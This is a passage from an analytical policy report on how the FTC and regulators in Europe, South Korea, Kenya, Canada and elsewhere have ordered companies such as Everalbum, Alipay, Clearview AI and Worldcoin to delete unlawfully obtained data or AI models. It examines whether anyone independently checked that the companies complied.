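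Hughes and Whitford also mention a $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney that required no deletion. That example is weaker because Disney may have had little to delete. The FTC alleged that Disney had failed to label some of its YouTube videos as made for children, which led YouTube to collect the children's data.

Meador defended the OkCupid settlement as law enforcement rather than regulation in advance. On this view, the FTC should stop the deception it has proved or alleged, but should not use settlements to tell companies how to run their businesses. That is a reasonable objection to a long list of new privacy duties, but a less convincing one to deletion, because deleting improperly obtained data addresses the past violation and need not restrict how the company operates afterwards.

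Mufarrige (2026), the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, made a more economic argument in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*. Speaking for himself rather than the Commission, he said that privacy is often a "secondary characteristic" of a product, less important to buyers than its price or function. He wants better evidence of when data practices do more harm than good, and cites research suggesting that people will often give up personal information for little compensation.

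The research is a poor guide to cases like OkCupid. Users who accept a discount in exchange for data have at least made a choice, which OkCupid's users could not do because they did not know about the transfer. Mufarrige also accepts that privacy is a core feature of some products. Dating sites appear to be among them, since the FTC's complaint quotes the statement "Your privacy is crucial" from Match's homepage.

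### The Rytr order

The other main argument is that strict orders could hold back American AI. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review all its final orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The first notable result concerned Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant.

In 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr's tool for writing customer reviews would help people post fake ones. Some users had generated thousands of reviews, and the commission's majority at the time thought the tool had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any service for generating reviews. Ferguson, then a dissenting commissioner, warned against "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle".

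In December 2025, the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cancelled the ban imposed on Rytr, with the company's consent. Ferguson and Meador, the only two commissioners, both voted for it. They concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation, because it did not allege that Rytr knew its customers were deceiving anyone, or even that anyone had published the reviews. They reasoned that the original order therefore burdened AI innovation without helping consumers.

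The Commission describes the Rytr order as a ban on a service and mentions no duty to delete data or models, so it was not a deletion order. It is relevant because the Action Plan's review covers every FTC order, including those that required companies to delete models. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* says the agency has reopened orders on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, and nearly always to modify them. The firm also has experience with deletion orders, having represented Everalbum in its settlement.

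The reasoning in Rytr would not transfer easily to Everalbum or Cambridge Analytica. In those cases the FTC alleged that the companies themselves had deceived people about their data, which is a conventional violation. Cancelling the orders would also not restore deleted models, though it would free Paravision from its remaining reporting duties.

A company that has not finished deleting has a reason to delay if it expects the next administration to cancel the order. It would still risk penalties in the meantime, so this is probably a minor temptation for most companies, but it is an argument for short deletion deadlines.

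### The case for deleting models

The officials who introduced model deletion wanted to stop companies from keeping what they gained by breaking the law. Chopra said the Everalbum order made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception", and the World Privacy Forum made the same argument in *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*.

This argument is especially strong where the FTC cannot impose a fine. Promising to describe its privacy practices accurately in future is little burden on a company, and OkCupid should have been doing that already. The serious objection is that deleting a whole model can be far out of proportion to the violation, but leaving the model alone in every case is too crude a response.

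### Deleting data that a company does not need

The FTC still orders deletion in some cases, such as that of Illuminate Education, which sells software to schools. A hacker breached the company's systems and gained access to the personal data of 10.1 million students, including health information. The FTC alleged that a supplier had warned the company about security weaknesses almost two years earlier. The same two commissioners unanimously approved the final order, dated June 5, 2026.

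The FTC gave Illuminate 90 days from the order's effective date to delete personal information that the company did not reasonably need to provide its services. Illuminate must also publish and follow a schedule for deleting data in future. If the order took effect on the day it was issued, the first deletion was due by September 3.

The Commission made these terms stricter after the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objected in a public comment that the draft did not limit what Illuminate could collect. EPIC (2026) warned of "gamesmanship by the company" if the duty remained too narrow. The final version also bars Illuminate from collecting or processing information it does not need. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, data that Illuminate's customers ask it to handle is exempt.

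EPIC welcomed the order and said it included many of the group's recommendations (EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026)). EPIC's deputy director, John Davisson, told a trade publication that people "across the political spectrum" increasingly wanted enforceable limits on personal data (Privacy Daily's *FTC Finalizes Student Privacy Settlement After 2021 Breach* (2026)).

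This deletion serves a different purpose from Everalbum's. Schools gave Illuminate the data so that it could provide a service, and the problem was that the company held it insecurely. Deleting what it doesn't need leaves less for the next hacker to steal. The remedy fits Meador's test, because it addresses the problem directly, and it takes no product away from the company.

Checking whether Illuminate's records are "reasonably necessary" is harder than checking whether a list of files has been deleted. Illuminate first decides which records it needs, and an inspector would have to understand its contracts with schools to dispute that decision. Everalbum's order was easier to check because it covered identifiable groups of data, such as the photos of everyone who had asked to deactivate an account.

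The FTC has taken a similar approach to age checks. In February 2026 it issued a policy meant to encourage websites to verify children's ages. As Mufarrige describes it, to benefit from the policy, a website must not keep the information it collects longer than the check requires. It must also get written assurance that any outside firm doing the checking will delete the information afterwards.

### Models, outside checks and enforcement

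The table lists nine orders, counting those against Nix and Kogan separately. Six of them covered models, the latest in 2023. These six came from only four cases, because three concerned Cambridge Analytica's data. One of the six, the order against Ring, contained exceptions.

No independent examiner is publicly known to have confirmed, under any of the nine orders, that a company deleted everything it was supposed to. Everalbum's order relied on the company's own sworn statements and on the FTC's power to ask for more. Illuminate must hire an outside assessor every two years to examine its security. A good assessor might notice old student records that should have been deleted, but isn't asked to look for them. British investigators made sure that data on some of Cambridge Analytica's seized equipment was safely destroyed, but they were acting under UK law and not checking compliance with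 the FTC's order.

No penalty or contempt action for failing to delete appears in documents or news reports about these nine orders. There may still have been one, and the lack of reports is only weak evidence that the companies complied, because the FTC would usually need a whistleblower, a leak or its own inspection to discover that a sworn statement was wrong. Outsiders could not detect such an error from Paravision's one-sentence answer.

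## Deletion orders outside the United States

Data protection authorities in the European Union can order erasure even if none of the people concerned has asked for it, as the EU's highest court confirmed in March 2024. In that case, a Budapest district council had obtained residents' records to work out who qualified for pandemic aid. The Hungarian authority ordered the council to delete the records of people who qualified but never applied.

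A company that disobeys such an order risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The authority can usually impose the fine itself, whereas the FTC has to sue. The authority can also demand access to the company's premises and equipment. But these powers are of limited use against a company with no office, staff or money in Europe.

### X, Grok and Opinion 28/2024

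X, formerly Twitter, runs its European business from Dublin, so its main privacy regulator is the Irish Data Protection Commission. In August 2024 the commission used an emergency power to ask the Irish High Court to stop X from training its chatbot, Grok, on European users' public posts. Within days X gave the court an undertaking (a formal promise) to stop using posts it had processed between May 7 and August 1. The commission ended the case in September after X agreed to make the undertaking permanent.

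The commission announced no outside check and no duty to destroy any version of Grok that X had already trained on the posts, although X had been processing them for almost three months. No judge decided whether the training was lawful. The commission opened an inquiry into that question in April 2025 but does not appear to have published a decision.

The dispute led the commission to ask the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, what should happen to a model that was trained unlawfully. Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024) lists measures that an authority can choose from, including a fine, a temporary limit on using the data, and erasure of the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the authority may order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both.

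Any measure must be proportionate. The authority can consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the violation, the volume of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It can also consider whether the company could fix the problem by retraining.

This is much closer to Wilf-Townsend's approach than to the FTC's "in whole or in part" wording. If 10,000 of a model's 100 million training images were unlawful, a European authority would probably start by having those images erased. Erasing them would not change the model, so the more serious threat to the company is an order to retrain the model or give it up.

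The EDPB also says that a company using another developer's model, such as a hospital that licenses a diagnostic model, should make an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. If a court or regulator has already found a violation, the hospital can't plausibly say it didn't know. The developer may also have to notify the hospital of an erasure. These steps could close a gap seen in the FTC orders against Everalbum, Ring and Amazon, which did not require the companies to recall customers' copies.

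However, a developer may be able to keep using a model if it can show that the model is anonymous. The EDPB says the unlawful training should not then affect the model's later operation, although authorities can still act against the training itself. A "mere assertion of anonymity" is not enough, and the developer has to show that the chance of anyone extracting personal data from the model is insignificant. This is hard for a large language model that has memorized some of its training text. A small model that predicts missed payments might pass easily, even if the developer took every record without permission. Someone who thinks companies should lose what they gain from unlawful data will find this unsatisfactory.

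No European data protection authority appears to have publicly ordered a company to erase a model since the opinion. The closest case is a copyright ruling from November 2025, in which a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of nine German song lyrics and ordered the company to stop reproducing the lyrics in them. OpenAI could appeal. The court did not order OpenAI to destroy the models, but the company may have to change them to comply. A week earlier, an English court had rejected a similar argument in Getty's case against Stability AI.

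### Alipay's scoring model

Five weeks after the opinion, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) ordered Alipay, a Chinese payment company, to destroy a model it had built for Apple. The model estimated whether a customer would have enough money to cover their App Store purchases, and its output was called an NSF ("non-sufficient funds") score. Alipay built the model using data that Kakao Pay, a Korean payment app, had given it about Kakao Pay's users.

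Kakao Pay sent Alipay the phone numbers, email addresses and registration dates of about 40.45 million users between June 2019 and May 2024, according to Edaily. Kakao Pay included all its users, even though only some would have used the app to pay Apple.

On January 22, 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won ($4.16 million) and Apple about 2.4 billion won ($1.68 million). It did not fine Alipay's Singapore company but ordered it to destroy the scoring model. Alipay had built the model and could have kept using it if PIPC had only fined the other two companies. *South Korea redefines privacy accountability with Alipay as test case* (Lee and Swift, 2025) calls the order a rare cross-border move. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, contrasts the Alipay case with a 2021 case, against the Korean chatbot company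 Scatter Lab, that confirmed the privacy law applied to AI training data.

Kakao Pay sued to overturn its own penalties, arguing that it had only passed information to a partner to help Apple prevent fraudulent payments. The Seoul Administrative Court ruled against it on June 11, 2026. Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat* reports that the court saw Alipay as working for Apple rather than for Kakao Pay. A company can often give data to its own contractor without asking each customer, but it needs a stronger legal basis to give data to another company's contractor. Kakao Pay was considering an appeal. Edaily reported that by July the police were also investigating the transfers.

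There appears to be no public confirmation that Alipay destroyed the model, and no public account of a Korean inspector examining Alipay's systems. Alipay has a good reason to comply, because it does business with Korean companies and an affiliate was a major shareholder in Kakao Pay. But a scoring model can be a small file, and Alipay could keep a copy without anyone in Korea noticing. In its announcement, the regulator described an order to destroy the model but did not mention the scores the model had already produced. An inspector would want to know whether Alipay or Apple still had those scores, because someone could train a replacement model to reproduce them.

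### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, has collected tens of billions of photos of people from the web. It computes a face embedding from each one and sells police a service that finds matches for a suspect's photo. Regulators on three continents have told it to delete people's data, with little visible effect.

| Where | What the regulator ordered | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
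| Canada (British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec), 2021 | Delete photos and embeddings of people in each province | Judges upheld the orders in British Columbia in December 2024 and Alberta in May 2025 |
| Australia, 2021 | Destroy Australians' photos and embeddings within 90 days | Regulator announced in August 2024 that it would take no further action for now |
| Italy and Greece, 2022 | Delete data on people there; a €20 million fine in each country | No public sign of compliance |
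| France, 2022 | Delete data on people in France within two months; €20 million fine | Regulator added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it complied |
| UK, 2022 | Delete UK residents' data; fine of about £7.5 million | In October 2025 a tribunal restored the regulator's case and sent it back to a lower tribunal |
| Netherlands, 2024 | Stop the violations; €30.5 million fine, with up to €5.1 million more for disobedience | Regulator said it was looking into holding the directors personally liable |

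Clearview's main defense is that these authorities have no power over it. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, Clearview's chief legal officer said the company had no office or customers in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. Even if he is wrong about the law, the decision may be unenforceable in practice, because American courts generally don't collect other countries' fines.

In October 2023 a UK tribunal overturned the fine and deletion notice that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had issued to Clearview. The company's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose work the tribunal considered outside the scope of data protection law. Two years later the Upper Tribunal disagreed, finding that the law could apply to Clearview as a private company even if its customers were foreign governments. This ruling decided only whether the ICO could act against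 Clearview, so the lower tribunal still had to consider the company's other objections before it had to delete anything.

In Canada, Clearview also argued that it could not obey. A photo from the web usually doesn't come with the subject's address, so the company said it could not tell which faces belonged to people in British Columbia. The province's commissioner had ordered only "best efforts", and pointed out that Clearview, while fighting a lawsuit in Illinois, had already filtered out photos with Illinois location data and websites with words such as "Chicago" in their URLs. The judge accepted that similar steps were possible.

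Filters like these would help, but they would miss a selfie with no location data on an American website. Clearview could find every resident's face only if the regulator supplied a photo of every resident, which would be worse for privacy than the original problem. Clearview could instead keep only photos of people it could place outside the country, but that might remove most of its database. A regulator that orders only "best efforts" avoids demanding the impossible, but has no clear standard for deciding when the company has finished.

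The orders against Clearview covered photos and embeddings. None is known to have required it to delete the model that computes the embeddings, so the company would still be able to process new photos after complying fully.

### Worldcoin in Kenya

Kenya had more success with Worldcoin, an identity and cryptocurrency project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The project scans irises with a device called the Orb to confirm that people are human. *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans* (Kagonye, 2026) reports that in 2023 the project offered Kenyans 25 crypto tokens, then worth about 8,200 shillings (under $60), for scans of their irises and faces.

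In June 2022, the office of Kenya's data protection commissioner told Tools for Humanity to restrict its data processing. The company's lawyer replied on September 14 that it would carry on. The next day, the office gave the company's German subsidiary a certificate to handle personal data in Kenya. Judge Kanyi Kimondo criticized the office's "laxity" in the High Court of Kenya's *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner v Tools for Humanity Corporation* (2024).

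Judge Kimondo then ordered the company to preserve all the personal data it had collected in Kenya between April 19, 2022 and August 8, 2023. According to his ruling, the company said the iris codes, which are strings of numbers computed from the scans, were in the United States. It said the images of faces and irises were in Italy or South Africa.

In May 2025 a different judge, Roselyne Aburili, ruled in the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) that the company had collected the biometric data unlawfully, partly because the payments undermined people's consent. She gave the company and its affiliates seven days to destroy the data under the commissioner's supervision. Her orders did not mention models or the earlier duty to preserve the same data.

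The foreign companies objected that nobody had properly served them with the court papers. Judge Aburili rejected this because they had sent Nairobi lawyers to argue the case and objected only at the end. A company that ignores a foreign court altogether, as Clearview has ignored some regulators, doesn't lose the objection this way. But Worldcoin wanted to resume operations in Kenya, which probably gave it a stronger reason to cooperate than any rule about court papers.

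The deletion took much longer than seven days. By November 2025 officials from the commissioner's office had traveled to Germany to oversee it, according to Nation's *Worldcoin*, and the court told the office to publish a confirmation. The confirmation is dated January 20, 2026, more than eight months after the deadline. Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026) reports that it followed a "comprehensive compliance audit". Katiba Institute, the civil society group that led the lawsuit, welcomed the result.

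This is stronger evidence than a company's own certificate, since the officials watching had no obvious stake in leaving a copy behind. But the published account leaves several gaps:

- The officials went to Germany, while the company had earlier placed the data in the United States, Italy and South Africa. It may have moved the data or deleted it remotely from Germany, but the quoted notice doesn't explain.
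- The notice covers data from "Kenyan citizens". The court's order covered people in Kenya more broadly, so a Ugandan who had joined the queue in Nairobi can't be sure from the notice that their scan is gone.
- The press reports give no count of records and no information about backups, or about any models trained on the images.

The commissioner could fill most of these gaps by publishing the audit with the security details removed.

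Worldcoin faces a separate deletion order in Germany, where Bavaria's data protection authority, BayLDA (2024), ordered it in December 2024 to delete some records collected without a sufficient legal basis and to set up a proper deletion procedure. The company said it would appeal. It told Biometric Update that the decision was based on old practices, and that it now encrypts iris codes, splits them into three pieces and deletes them from its own systems. But the pieces remain in databases. An authority that wants them erased would need to establish who controls those databases and whether anyone can still use the pieces together to recognize a person.

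### Prosecution in the UK

In an early case, the UK used criminal law against SCL Elections, a company affiliated with Cambridge Analytica. David Carroll, an American academic, had asked the company for the data it held about him and was dissatisfied with its answer. The company argued that he had no right to the data because he was not a British citizen and did not live in the UK. The ICO disagreed and in May 2018 issued a notice requiring the company to give him the information.

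SCL Elections ignored the notice. In January 2019 it pleaded guilty through its administrators, who were winding up its affairs, and a court fined it £15,000 plus £6,000 in costs. The notice was about access to data, but ignoring a notice to delete data would have been the same offense. The company was insolvent, so its creditors would have borne the cost of the small fine, and the conviction did not by itself get Carroll his data. Britain has since replaced this offense with much larger civil fines, which the ICO can impose itself.

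Criminal law may be more useful against people than against companies. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The risk of arrest on a trip to Europe is harder to dismiss than a fine the company doesn't intend to pay, although a manager who never visits Europe could ignore the complaint too.

### Reach, checks and models

| Case | Did the authority have reach over the company? | Did anyone independent check? | Did the order touch models? |
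|---|---|---|---|
| X, Ireland | Yes, through its Dublin company | No check announced | It stopped training on certain posts; no announced duty to delete a model |
| Alipay, South Korea | Partly, through its Korean business ties | None reported | Yes, Alipay had to destroy the scoring model |
| Clearview, several countries | Very little in practice | None known | No, only photos and embeddings |
| Worldcoin, Kenya | Yes, once it joined the case and wanted to return | Yes, the regulator's officials | No |

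Whether a country can enforce a deletion order against a foreign company seems to depend more on what the company stands to lose there than on how broadly the country's law is written. European law is at least as strict as Kenya's, but Clearview has no European business to protect. A regulator dealing with such a company might do better to stop local customers from using its service, as Sweden did in 2021 when it fined its police for using Clearview. A regulator can enforce that kind of restriction, although it doesn't delete the photos.

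Of the orders in this section, only Korea's order to Alipay required a company to destroy a model, and nobody independent is known to have checked that Alipay complied. Korea could follow Kenya's approach and send officials to check. They would need to inspect evidence including the training records, the backups and whatever now produces Apple's scores, because an empty folder alone would not show that the model was destroyed.
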